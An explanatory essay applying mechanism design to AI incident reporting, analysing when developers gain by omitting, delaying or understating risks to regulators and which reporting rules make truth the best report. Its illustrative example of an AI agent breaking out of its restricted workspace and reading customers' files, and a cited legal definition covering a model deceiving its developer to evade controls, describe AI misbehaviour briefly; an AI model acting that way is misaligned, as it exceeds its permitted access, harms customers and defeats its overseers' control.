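# Strategy-proof incident reporting: when AI developers gain by misreporting their own risks

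## The developer, the regulator and the meaning of a truthful report

Incident reporting rules are strategy-proof if an AI developer does best by telling the truth about dangers in its own systems, whatever other developers report. The idea comes from mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies how to reach a good decision when the people who hold the relevant information also have a stake in the result. Economists have used it mainly for auctions, taxation, public works and the regulation of firms. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies the vocabulary of mechanism design to AI, with the regulator as the designer of the rules and the companies that provide models as the players.

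The developer normally learns of an incident before the regulator does. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe how government has less information than the companies that build frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. They also explain why a company might keep quiet. A report can damage its reputation, expose it to lawsuits and pass commercial secrets to competitors, and a company that reports alone takes on disadvantages that its rivals avoid. They count misreporting, deliberate or inadvertent, among the threats to their own proposal. Incentives mostly affect deliberate misreporting, since a developer without the staff to keep proper logs will file poor reports under almost any rule.

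California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", and the EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Such regulations usually leave the monitoring of a system to the organisations that build or run it, so the developer also decides, at least at first, whether there is anything to report.

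### The reporting game

The regulator moves first and announces a rule. The developer then sees a risk signal, which is anything it privately knows about a danger in its system, such as an incident, a near miss, a test result or an estimate. It chooses a report, and silence counts as one. The regulator may accept the report or check it by asking for logs, running tests or questioning staff. The rule then determines a consequence based on the report and the findings of any check, such as an audit, a fine, a payment, a restriction on the system or nothing at all. Because the developer knows the rule in advance, it can choose the report with the best expected consequence for itself. The purpose of this setup is to test whether the scheme would still work if developers were dishonest, without assuming that they are.

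The assumption that the regulator announces the rule and then sticks to it may not hold. An agency might invite candid reports so that the industry can learn from them, then use those reports to impose fines. Developers who expect this will respond to the fines rather than the invitation. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and note that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals call for conflicting designs.

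Misreporting takes several forms. Imagine an AI agent that breaks out of its restricted workspace during a routine coding job and reads customers' files.

- Omission: the developer files no report.
- Delay: it files the report three months later, after a product launch.
- Understatement: it reports that the agent read one customer's files when the logs show forty.
- Reclassification: it records the episode as a near miss, or as expected behaviour in a test.
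- Invention: it reports a second break-out that never happened, to show off its monitoring.
- Exaggeration: it presents a small lapse as proof that all agents of this type are out of control, just as a rival prepares to release one.

Delay is easy to overlook because everything in a late report may be true. *Screening for breakthroughs* (2020) models an agent who privately makes a discovery at some date and can disclose it later. In that model, being truthful means being willing to report promptly, so the date of the discovery is part of the agent's private information. The same approach suits a developer that finds a danger sign in March and reports it in June.

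Reclassification depends on how the law defines a reportable incident. The EU definition of a serious incident requires that harm has occurred, so it excludes near misses. The Californian definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. A developer may therefore be able to avoid reporting an event by describing its setting a little differently.

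An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. It has already happened, and can in principle be verified through logs, witnesses or victims. A near miss is also a past event, but deciding that it could have ended in harm takes some judgement. (Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents.) An early warning is a report that harm may occur in future, often with a probability, and needs to be treated differently.

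Suppose a developer privately puts the chance of a serious accident this year at 20% but reports 2%. A year without an accident is consistent with both figures, and if an accident happens, the developer can point out that it never reported zero risk. Over fifty independent forecasts like this, the regulator would expect one accident if the reported figures were accurate and ten if the private ones were, so the difference would show. But serious accidents are hopefully too rare for the regulator to make that comparison. A regulator can punish a false statement about an incident once the facts come out, but there may be no single fact that makes an early warning false. A rule for early warnings therefore has to reward or penalise the reported probability according to what happens.

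### What it means for truth to be the best report

*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for that year's economics prize, follows Leonid Hurwicz in defining a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A reporting form and the regulator's announced responses together fit this definition. In a *direct* mechanism, each message is a statement of the sender's private information, which economists call the sender's type. The developer's type here is its risk signal.

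Write *t* for a developer's true signal, *t′* for any false one, *m* for the reports of all other developers, *g* for the rule and *u* for the developer's payoff. The mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every developer and for every *t*, *t′* and *m*,

u(g(t, m), t) ≥ u(g(t′, m), t).

Under a strategy-proof rule, a developer never does better with a false report than with the true one, and it can know this without any beliefs about its competitors. When the regulator cannot use payments, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that, in quite general settings, few rules other than dictatorial ones are strategy-proof. Partly for that reason, much of the theory moved to a weaker condition.

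That weaker condition is Bayesian incentive compatibility: truth gives the best payoff on average, given the developer's beliefs about the others' signals and assuming that the others tell the truth. Because it has to hold only on average, the condition is easier to satisfy but also easier to break. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives a bargaining example. A seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, with all four combinations equally likely. Each reports privately to a mediator. If the reports are $0 and $100, they trade at $50. If the seller reports $80 and the buyer $100, they trade at $80 with probability 5/6. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer $20, they trade at $20 with the same probability. If the reports are $80 and $20, they do not trade. A seller with value $0 expects $33.33 whether he tells the truth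 or claims $80, so honesty is tied for the best choice. But if he learns that the buyer has reported $100, he expects about $67 (5/6 of $80) from lying, compared with $50 from telling the truth. A scheme of this type for AI developers could fail as soon as one company's report leaked to another.

Ex post incentive compatibility still assumes that the other developers report truthfully, but it requires truth to be a developer's best report whatever the others' signals turn out to be. A developer that learned those signals would therefore have no reason to change its report. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, note that this is the same as strategy-proofness when each participant's payoff depends only on its own type. That condition is often doubtful for risk signals. A type in textbook examples is usually a person's preference, but a risk signal is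 information, and what one developer knows about a training method may matter to every other developer that uses it.

Bergemann and Morris analyze a public good, which can be read as a testing facility shared by several developers. Its value to each developer is that developer's own signal plus a fraction *w* of the others' signals. With suitable payments, truthful reporting is ex post incentive compatible for every *w* but strategy-proof only when *w* is zero, because a developer that expects others to lie will want to correct for the lie. Its best report is its own signal plus *w* times the amount by which the others have understated theirs. Suppose two developers have signals 0.6 and 0.4, and *w* = 0.5. If the second reports 0.2, the first's best report is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. If the second is honest, the first's best report is 0.6. As the developers reason repeatedly about each other's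 best reports, the corrections shrink to zero, leaving truth as the only sensible report, if *w* is below 1 for two developers or below 1/4 for five. A single developer facing a regulator has no other developer's report to consider, so the three conditions become one.

Voluntary participation separately requires that no developer, knowing its own signal, does worse inside the scheme than outside it. This matters because the developers with the worst news have the most reason to leave. The Swedish Academy's survey describes a public-goods mechanism that is truthful in the Bayesian sense and fully efficient, but some participants would rather quit once they know their own type, so it works only if participation is compulsory. A statute can compel participation, at least from companies that want to stay in the jurisdiction. For voluntary schemes, Kolt and colleagues propose sharing developers'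 safety information only with those who contribute their own, and suggest an upfront deposit that members get back in instalments as they report in good faith.

### The revelation principle

There are endlessly many possible reporting schemes, with different forms, scales and follow-up questions. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. It holds that a direct mechanism in which truth is an equilibrium can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone.)

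To prove this, let *m(t)* be the message, honest or not, that a developer with signal *t* sends in equilibrium under any given scheme. We can build a new scheme that asks for the signal itself and responds to a report of *t′* with the consequence that *m(t′)* would have brought under the old one. If a developer with signal *t* could gain by claiming *t′*, it could already have gained in the old scheme by sending *m(t′)* instead of *m(t)*. But *m(t)* was its best message there, so it cannot gain by misreporting its signal in the new scheme.

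Suppose every developer understates severity by one grade on a five-grade form, and the regulator responds to each grade in a known way. The regulator could instead ask for the true grade, subtract one itself and respond as before. Developers would get the same responses but would no longer have a reason to lie. So an analyst who wants to know whether a result is achievable needs to check only schemes that ask for the truth directly and give developers no reason to lie. If none of those achieves the result, no other reporting scheme will.

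The principle has some limits that matter for AI reporting. Its proof assumes that a developer with any signal can imitate a developer with any other. Evidence can break this assumption, and *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) credits Green and Laffont (1986) with first noticing that the principle can then fail. Consider three developers, one with a severe fault, one with a moderate fault and one with none. By hiding some logs, the severe developer can pass for moderate and the moderate one can pass for clean, but the severe one has left too many traces to pass for clean. The regulator wants to pause only the severe developer. No truthful scheme can do this, because it would have to let the moderate developer go free, and the severe one would then claim to be moderate. If the regulator instead pauses anyone who reports a fault of either size, the moderate developer hides its logs and goes free,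 while the severe one cannot pass for clean and is paused. The regulator gets the right result, but only because the moderate developer lied. According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), the principle holds in a setting of this type exactly when imitation is transitive, meaning that if type A can pass for type B and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C.

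The revelation principle can also fail when the designer cannot fully commit to the announced rule, an exception from earlier work that Wu (2020) lists in *The revelation principle fails when the format of each agent's strategy is an action*. Even when a truthful equivalent exists, it may require a power that the regulator lacks. In the model of *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), participants report probabilities, earn a score for accuracy and may win an approval, and they inflate their reports. A truthful version with the same outcome exists, but it charges a fee on approval, which the scheme under study does not.

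Even if truthful reporting is an equilibrium, developers may play a different one. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, constructs a reporting game in which two agents each want to do whatever the other does, so both telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. Two AI companies that each fear being the only one to admit a problem might be in a similar position. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that the agents will play the equilibrium the designer likes best. Unrestricted payments, which few safety agencies could afford, largely remove the problem, because the designer can adjust them until truth-telling is the only equilibrium while barely changing the intended result.

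### A developer with something to hide

A developer has a system that carries either a high or a low risk, and only the developer knows which. If it reports "high", the regulator orders a pause that costs the developer K. If it reports "low", nothing happens, and nobody checks the report.

| True risk | Payoff from reporting "high" | Payoff from reporting "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High | −K | 0 |
| Low | −K | 0 |

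The high-risk developer gains 0 − (−K) = K by reporting "low". The low-risk developer also reports "low", truthfully. The regulator gets the same report from both, so it learns nothing. If it thought that one system in five was high-risk before reading the report, it still thinks so afterwards. With K at $40 million, the scheme in effect offers high-risk developers $40 million to lie, even though theirs are the honest reports the regulator needs.

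Both low-risk and high-risk developers will prefer to report truthfully only if the two rows of the table differ. The regulator can make them differ by demanding proof of low risk that a high-risk developer cannot produce. Audits can also do this if they catch enough of the lies and the sanction is heavy enough to outweigh K. Other sources, such as employees, outside testers or rival developers, can contradict a false report. Payments alone are less helpful, because a bonus for reporting "high" raises both entries in that column equally. A bonus above K would therefore tempt the low-risk developer to report "high" as well.

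The developer may also fear the harm itself. Suppose a high-risk system has a 10% chance of an accident unless the regulator pauses it. If the accident would cost the developer $500 million, hiding the risk has an expected cost of $50 million. That is more than the $40 million pause, so the developer prefers to report "high". If the accident would cost it only $200 million, with the public bearing the rest, the expected cost is $20 million and the developer gains $20 million by lying. A developer with $500 million at stake would have paused the system without any order. The regulator most needs a true report from the developer that expects to lose less from the accident than from the pause.

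## Reports that no one can check

The high-risk developer in the last example lied because it wanted to avoid the pause whatever its system's risk. The same problem arises with any number of risk levels and any set of responses. Suppose a developer ranks the regulator's responses in the same order whatever signal it receives, nobody checks its report, and the regulator neither pays nor fines it. Then a rule can make honest reporting the developer's best choice only if it gives the same response to every report.

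The proof is short. Hold the other developers' reports fixed at *m* and take any two signals, *t* and *t′*. Because the developer's ranking does not depend on its signal, we can write its payoff as u(g(t, m)). A developer with signal *t* must not gain by reporting *t′*, and a developer with signal *t′* must not gain by reporting *t*:

u(g(t, m)) ≥ u(g(t′, m)) and u(g(t′, m)) ≥ u(g(t, m)).

Both conditions can hold only if the two payoffs are equal. If the developer is never indifferent between two different responses, the regulator must also respond to both reports in the same way. The developer's own report then cannot change how the regulator treats it, though its rivals' reports still can.

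Suppose a form has five grades of severity that lead to pauses of zero, one, three, six and twelve months. Every developer prefers a shorter pause, so they all tick the lowest grade. The regulator could remove the reason to lie by ordering a three-month pause whichever box the developer ticks. It might then get honest answers, which it could use to study accidents or warn the industry, but not to decide how long this developer should pause. Reporting systems that promise not to punish the reporter rely on the same logic, and they work only if developers believe the promise. By the revelation principle, a longer questionnaire or a cleverly worded interview would not help, as long as a developer can give any answer whatever it knows about its risks.

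### What the proof leaves open

The developer may not care which of two safeguards the regulator demands. Suppose a model could help with either computer hacking or biological weapons, and the regulator can demand a safeguard against one of them. If each safeguard would cost the developer $5 million, it has no reason to lie about which danger is greater. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) analyzes a similar case in which a seller wants to sell one of several products and does not care which, so the seller can credibly tell the buyer which product is best. An unchecked report may therefore reliably identify the greater danger even when its estimate of the danger's size is worthless.

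Their paper also shows how some information can get through even when the sender has a favourite. A think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank values the second reform at 2, the first at 1 and the status quo at 0, whichever reform is good. The lawmaker passes a reform only if the chance that it is the good one is at least 3/4, and is indifferent at exactly 3/4. In equilibrium, the think tank recommends the second reform whenever it is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. A recommendation of the second reform is therefore right three times in four, and the lawmaker follows it half the time. It is credible only because it gives the think tank no advantage: its average payoff is 1, the same as for recommending the first reform, which the lawmaker always passes when it is recommended.

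A regulator could create the same kind of tie by drawing lots. If each month of a pause costs the developer the same amount, the developer is indifferent between a certain pause of four months and a coin toss between eight months and none. The regulator could impose the certain pause after a report of moderate risk and toss the coin after a report of high risk. But it would then have to let half of the systems it knew to be dangerous go ahead without a pause. In *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, Corrao and Dai (2024) study a mediator who can add noise to the messages of a sender with a fixed ranking. They find that the sender's payoff must be uncorrelated with what the receiver comes to believe, although the two need not be independent.

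### When interests partly agree

A developer that would bear much of the cost of an accident wants more precaution when its signal indicates a riskier system, though perhaps less than the regulator wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such a sender can communicate through cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check.

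Let *t* be a number between 0 and 1 that measures the risk of the developer's system. The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. After reading the report, it chooses a level of precaution *y* on the same scale. Its loss is (y − t)², so its ideal is y = t, and the loss quadruples when the distance from that ideal doubles. The developer's loss is (y − t + b)², so its ideal is y = t − b, where *b* measures the conflict of interest. With b = 0.05, a developer whose system has a risk of 0.60 wants precautions of 0.55.

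Exactly honest reporting cannot last here. If the regulator believed every report, this developer would report 0.55. If the regulator expected that and added 0.05 to every report, the developer would report 0.50, so that the regulator still arrived at 0.55.

Vaguer reports can be honest, though. Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium the range of risks splits into intervals, and the developer in effect reports only which interval its risk lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right. Dean's lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2017), derive the intervals in two steps.

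The first step concerns the regulator. If it learns only that the risk lies between two cut-offs, its best response is the midpoint. The second concerns a developer whose risk is exactly at a cut-off *c*. It must be indifferent between the response to the interval below and the response to the interval above, because otherwise developers just to one side of *c* would claim to be on the other. Its ideal, c − b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the neighbouring cut-offs are c⁻ below and c⁺ above, then

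c − b = ½ [(c⁻ + c)/2 + (c + c⁺)/2],

which rearranges to

c⁺ − c = (c − c⁻) − 4b.

Each interval is shorter than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 in this example. If there are three intervals and the lowest has length L, then L + (L − 0.2) + (L − 0.4) = 1, so L is about 0.533. The cut-offs are therefore at about 0.53 and 0.87, and the regulator responds to the three possible reports with precautions of about 0.27, 0.70 and 0.93. A fourth interval would not fit, because the lowest would then have length 0.55 and the highest −0.05.

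The lowest report covers more than half of all possible risks, while the highest covers only about 13% of them. Reports are vaguest where risk is low because every developer would like to seem a little safer than it is. A claim of low risk is credible only if the response to it is so lax that riskier developers would rather not make it. For example, a developer with a risk of 0.55, just inside the middle interval, wants precautions of 0.50. The nearest responses are 0.27 and 0.70, and 0.70 is closer, so it reports truthfully. If the regulator splits the lowest interval in half to get more detail, the responses there become about 0.13 and 0.40. The developer prefers 0.40 to 0.70, so it now understates its risk. Adding grades at the low-risk end of a reporting form can therefore make reports less honest.

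Other equilibria are less informative. With b = 0.05, one has two intervals, with a cut-off at 0.6. In another, called the "babbling" equilibrium, the developer's reports carry no information and the regulator ignores them. This equilibrium exists no matter how small the conflict is, since nobody gains by writing careful reports for a regulator that ignores them. Sobel and Crawford show that, before the developer learns its signal, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. But the words on the form mean only what both sides expect them to mean, and Dean points out that the messages could just as well be the names of football teams. The regulator therefore cannot make the developer play the preferred equilibrium by redesigning the form.

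The number of intervals depends on *b* and can be as high as seven at *b* = 0.01. Once *b* reaches 0.25, a single round of unchecked reporting conveys nothing, even though both sides still want more precaution for riskier systems. A rule that makes the developer pay for more of the harm can therefore improve its reports without any checking, because it brings the developer's preferred level of precaution closer to the regulator's.

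A go-between, such as an industry body that collects reports and advises the regulator, would make little difference when *b* is small. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) calculate the best result a neutral mediator can achieve when the regulator can ignore its advice. With that mediator, the regulator's expected loss is b(1 − b)/3, or 0.0158 at b = 0.05, compared with 0.0159 for direct reports. The mediator achieves this improvement only by adding noise to its recommendations. For *b* up to 1/8, the two sides can achieve the same result without a mediator by talking in two rounds.

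### Letting the developer choose, above a minimum

The regulator does much better if it can commit in advance to a set of precaution levels it will accept and let the developer pick one. Economists call this delegation, and the literature on it goes back to Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*. As Alonso and Matouschek (2008) explain in *Optimal delegation*, when the regulator cannot attach payments to its decisions, designing the best rule comes down to choosing which levels to permit.

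In the present example, the best rule is to let the developer choose any level of precaution that is at least *b*. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No. Transfers*, established that a rule of this kind is the best one that does not use chance, and Goltsman and colleagues proved that adding chance cannot improve it. (Goltsman and colleagues assume that the informed party wants a higher action than the decision-maker does, so their rule sets a ceiling. The floor is its mirror image.)

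When it is used as a reporting rule, the developer reports its risk, and the regulator sets precautions at the reported risk minus *b* or at *b*, whichever is higher. With b = 0.05, a report of 0.60 leads to precautions of 0.55, and any report of 0.10 or less leads to 0.05.

This is strategy-proof because no developer can do better than to report its true risk. A developer with a risk t of at least 2b gets its ideal level, t − b, by telling the truth. A developer with a risk below 2b would like less than the floor. If it tells the truth, it gets the floor, and any other report gets it the floor or something higher, which is further from what it wants. The argument still holds with many developers if each one's report affects only its own precautions, and if the level it wants does not depend on its rivals' signals or precautions. A developer that wanted to be careful only if its competitors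 were careful too would break the second condition.

We can also check that *b* is the right height for the floor. Under a floor at *f*, developers with risks below f + b get *f*, and the rest get t − b. The regulator's expected loss is

(f³ + b³)/3 + b²(1 − f − b).

As the floor f rises, the loss changes at the rate f² − b². This rate is negative below *b* and positive above it, so the loss is smallest at f = b, where it equals b² − (4/3)b³, or about 0.0023 when b = 0.05.

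The table compares the arrangements for b = 0.05. Without a report, the regulator sets precautions at 0.5 for everyone, and its expected loss is the variance of the risk, 1/12.

| Arrangement | Regulator's expected loss | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Unchecked report, three intervals | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Unchecked report through the best mediator | 0.0158 | 0.0183 |
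| Developer chooses, with a floor at 0.05 | 0.0023 | 0.0003 |

The floor rule cuts the regulator's loss to about a seventh of its loss under unchecked talk. The regulator accepts a small, known error of 0.05 for most systems and avoids the large errors that come from vague reports. When *b* is this small, nearly all of the gain comes from letting the developer choose, since the loss would be only about 0.0024 even with a floor at zero. The height of the floor matters more when the developer's and regulator's interests differ more. At *b* = 0.2, the regulator's loss is about 0.029 with the best floor and 0.035 with a floor at zero.

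The developer also gains in this example, but that is not always the case. Melumad and Shibano show that when the two sides disagree enough, communication can help the decision-maker and hurt the informed party. They suggest this may help explain why the law sometimes limits the information regulators can elicit.

The regulator will be tempted to break its promise. Once a developer honestly reports a risk of 0.60, the regulator knows the risk and would rather require precautions of 0.60, but the rule obliges it to accept 0.55. If developers expect it to break the promise, they will misstate their risks, and the regulator will again learn, at best, which of three broad intervals the risk falls in. Giving developers a legal right to choose any level of precautions above the minimum would remove the temptation, but it would also stop the regulator from acting on an honest report of great danger.

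The regulator also has to know *b*, and some developers may be more reckless than others. A single limit for everyone may work better than offering several sets of permitted precautions and letting developers reveal how reckless they are by choosing among them. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that a single limit is better if the decision-maker's utility is sufficiently concave, which roughly means that large mistakes are much worse for it than small ones, as seems true of a safety regulator.

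No floor helps if interests conflict too strongly. Once *b* reaches 0.5, the best floor is 0.5 and the regulator's loss is 1/12, the same as with no report. A developer that wants as little precaution as possible, whatever its risk, will always choose the floor, wherever the regulator sets it. The response is then the same for every risk, as the first proof requires. To respond differently to different risks, the regulator would need something beyond the developer's report, such as evidence or audits.

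### Reputation in repeated reporting

Developers and regulators usually deal with each other more than once, so both have something to lose if trust breaks down. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) study a decision-maker whose promises are only partly binding, and show how repeated dealings can support those promises. A regulator that overrides one honest report may get less honest ones afterwards. Alonso and Matouschek also find that when conflicts of interest are small, the best rule still lets the informed party choose freely up to a threshold, as it would if the decision-maker could commit fully.

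The developer's credibility is at stake. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models situations in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge the other's reliability only by its conduct. People become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. A developer that cares nothing for safety may therefore report honestly for years so that the regulator will believe it later. Sobel also describes when someone benefits from exploiting a reputation built this way.

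Some invented figures show where the limit lies. Suppose a developer reports every quarter, and the truth always comes out soon afterwards. While the regulator trusts it, the developer avoids extra precautions that would cost $2 million a quarter. One lie ends that trust for good. If the developer values a dollar next quarter at 95 cents today, its future trust is worth

2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 2 × 0.95/0.05 = $38 million.

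If an honest report would lead to a restriction costing $5 million, the developer reports honestly, since lying would save $5 million but lose $38 million. If the report would lead to the $40 million pause from the earlier example, the developer gains $2 million by lying. If it would delay a product launch at a cost of $300 million, the developer gains $262 million by lying. Trust would have to be worth almost $16 million a quarter to deter that last lie.

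Trust is also worth less to a developer with a short time horizon. If the owners plan to sell the company in a year and care only about the next four quarters, it has about $7 million at stake instead of $38 million. A buyer might pay more for a trusted company, but only if it can tell that the trust is deserved.

A good record on small matters may tell the regulator little about what will happen on a large one. Suppose the regulator believes that one developer in ten is honest on principle and that the others are opportunists. If opportunists lied half the time when they had something small to hide, then four honest reports of small problems would raise the chance that a developer is honest on principle from 10% to 64%:

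0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁴) = 0.64.

But opportunists who understand the value of trust will not lie about small problems. If all of them report small problems honestly, the four reports do not help distinguish the two groups, and the chance remains 10%. A regulator that expected careless liars would trust the developer far too much when the developer finally had something to gain by lying.

These figures assume that every lie is discovered. If only half are, a developer loses $19 million of trust per lie on average, and it will hide any problem that would cost more than that to report. Reputation is even less effective at keeping early warnings honest, because a year without an accident does not reveal that the developer understated the probability of one.

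## Silence about incidents that could be proved

Developers can support some of their claims with evidence, such as access logs, test results or an outside laboratory's records. Suppose a developer can withhold this evidence but cannot forge it. A developer whose system does badly on a test can then show the regulator the result or withhold it, but cannot present a better score.

Only fairly precise claims can be proved. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, contrasts a seller who states a diamond's weight, which a third party can easily check, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" is like the doctor's claim, while "The agent left its workspace in 3 of 1,000 test runs" is closer to the seller's, if the logs exist.

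### Why silence comes to mean the worst

Let *x* be a system's safety, from 0 for the most dangerous system to 1 for the safest, the reverse of the risk scale used above. Before it sees any evidence, the regulator considers every value of *x* equally likely. It relaxes its precautions as its estimate of *x* rises, so every developer wants a high estimate. The regulator knows that each developer has a test result that proves the value of *x* for its own system.

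If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would put the safety of each system at 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 would then do better to show its result, leaving only those between 0 and 0.5 silent, with an average of 0.25. Those above 0.25 would therefore show their results too, which would lower the average of the rest to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer above 0 has disclosed and the regulator takes silence to mean the worst possible result.

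The same reasoning applies to vague reports. In Grossman's example, a seller who promises "at least six" apples in a box must have exactly six, because if he had seven, he would have promised seven and charged more. Similarly, a developer that can prove its exact number of break-outs but reports only "fewer than ten" presumably had nine.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the result without going down the scale step by step. A developer can always disclose everything, so it will send a vaguer report only if the regulator will then rate it at least as highly as it would after full disclosure. The regulator therefore underrates no developer. Because a rational regulator's estimates are right on average, it cannot overrate any developer either, so it rates every developer correctly.

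When the regulator could not check reports, developers who all wanted the same thing told it nothing. Here the same preferences lead to full disclosure, because only a safe developer can prove that it is safe. The regulator can also write the inference into its rule by announcing that it will assume the worst *x* consistent with the evidence it receives. Each developer then does best by showing all its evidence, whatever its rivals report, so the rule is strategy-proof.

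The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Developers cannot forge evidence, and the regulator can check it for free.
- Showing evidence costs the developer nothing.
- The regulator knows that the developer has a finding and can tell when it has left something out. Milgrom points out that this amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- Every developer wants to look as safe as possible, and the regulator knows this.
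- The regulator has time to take in all the evidence.
- The regulator draws the sceptical conclusion from silence and acts on it.

Milgrom also considers a decision-maker with limited time. If a developer has run 20 similar tests and the regulator can read only five, there is an equilibrium in which the developer submits its five best results and the regulator assumes that the other 15 were no better than the worst of those five. This protects the regulator from being fooled on average, but only if it knows there were 20 tests.

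### Do people read silence sceptically?

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the last assumption in an experiment. A sender with private information could disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver then had to act on the disclosure or the silence. The researchers also asked participants what they believed, so they could compare those beliefs with what participants did.

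Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback, so the senders who withheld information were mostly responding sensibly to how receivers behaved.

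Even a modest share of trusting readers stops the unravelling. Suppose a fraction *n* of a developer's audience takes silence to mean average safety, 0.5, while the rest read it correctly, and the developer cares about the average estimate. If developers below a cut-off *T* stay silent, the sceptical readers put their safety at T/2. The developer at the cut-off is indifferent when

T = n × 0.5 + (1 − n) × T/2,

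which gives T = n/(1 + n). If one reader in five is trusting, the most dangerous sixth of developers stay silent. If half are, the most dangerous third do.

Safety regulators have more expertise than experimental participants and more reason to be suspicious. But they may also get too little feedback to learn from their mistakes, since an incident that a developer successfully hides may never come to light. A VoxEU column concludes from this research that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A written rule about missing evidence could help regulators in the same way, because officials would not have to work out for themselves what a developer's silence implies.

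### Developers with nothing to show

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a silent developer has not completed a test or has completed it and disliked the result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. He argues that some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can hide among them. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also find that investors' uncertainty about whether managers have information leads to partial disclosure.

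Suppose a finding exists with chance *q*, whatever the system's safety. Developers with findings below some cut-off *T* stay silent, along with all those that have no finding. The regulator's estimate after silence is an average over the two groups. Developers without a finding have weight 1 − q and an average safety of 1/2. Those hiding a finding have weight qT and an average safety of T/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between showing its result, which earns it an estimate of *T*, and staying silent. Therefore

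T = [(1 − q)/2 + qT²/2] / [(1 − q) + qT].

Multiplying out gives qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that a finding exists | Developers stay silent below | Share of all developers hiding a finding | Share of silent developers hiding a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

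As *q* approaches 1, the cut-off falls slowly to 0 and full disclosure returns. At *q* = 0.9, a developer that knows its system's safety is 0.05 can stay silent, and the regulator will treat it as 0.24. The hidden findings are the ones that show the lowest safety, which the regulator most needs to see. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 would require a finding to exist about 99.99% of the time.

In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith suggests that this model suits drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders cannot observe. He is less convinced that it explains earnings forecasts, because a company almost certainly knows something about its own earnings. Similarly, a developer with millions of users probably knows something about its everyday failures, though perhaps not about rare capabilities that only a special test would reveal. Smith also cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and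 Ma (2020), who find that such models cannot explain how often managers volunteer bad news. Fear of litigation and the value of a reputation for frankness may explain some of these disclosures.

Damages for silence can encourage more of it. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who hides a finding and may later have to pay the buyer a multiple of what the buyer overpaid. If investigators catch half of those who hide findings and the multiple is 1.5, the expected damages are three-quarters of the gain, so hiding is still profitable. Buyers who expect compensation will also pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, which makes silence more attractive. With these figures and q = 0.9, the cut-off in the uniform example rises from 0.24 to about 0.36. This effect depends on the damages going to the buyers and on the expected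 damages being smaller than the gain. A fine paid to the state would not raise the price that buyers offer.

### When evidence is expensive to show

A developer may stay silent even when everyone knows it has a finding, if disclosure is expensive. It may have to pay lawyers and engineers to prepare the logs, or reveal details of its training methods to competitors. Smith traces this explanation to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983).

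Let *d* be what a developer loses by showing a finding, measured on the same scale as safety. A developer at the cut-off, T, gets T − d if it discloses and T/2 if it stays silent. These are equal when T = 2d. With d = 0.05, the least safe tenth of developers stay silent, and the regulator correctly puts their average safety at 0.05. Once *d* reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

On average, the developers would be better off without disclosure. The regulator's estimates average 0.5 whether or not developers show their results, so when the safer ones disclose, their total gain from more favorable estimates equals the others' total loss. In the example, the average developer spends 0.045 on disclosure with no offsetting gain. An industry might therefore lobby against disclosure even though most of its members would disclose voluntarily. The public may still benefit from disclosure, since the regulator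 can direct its precautions at the systems that need them.

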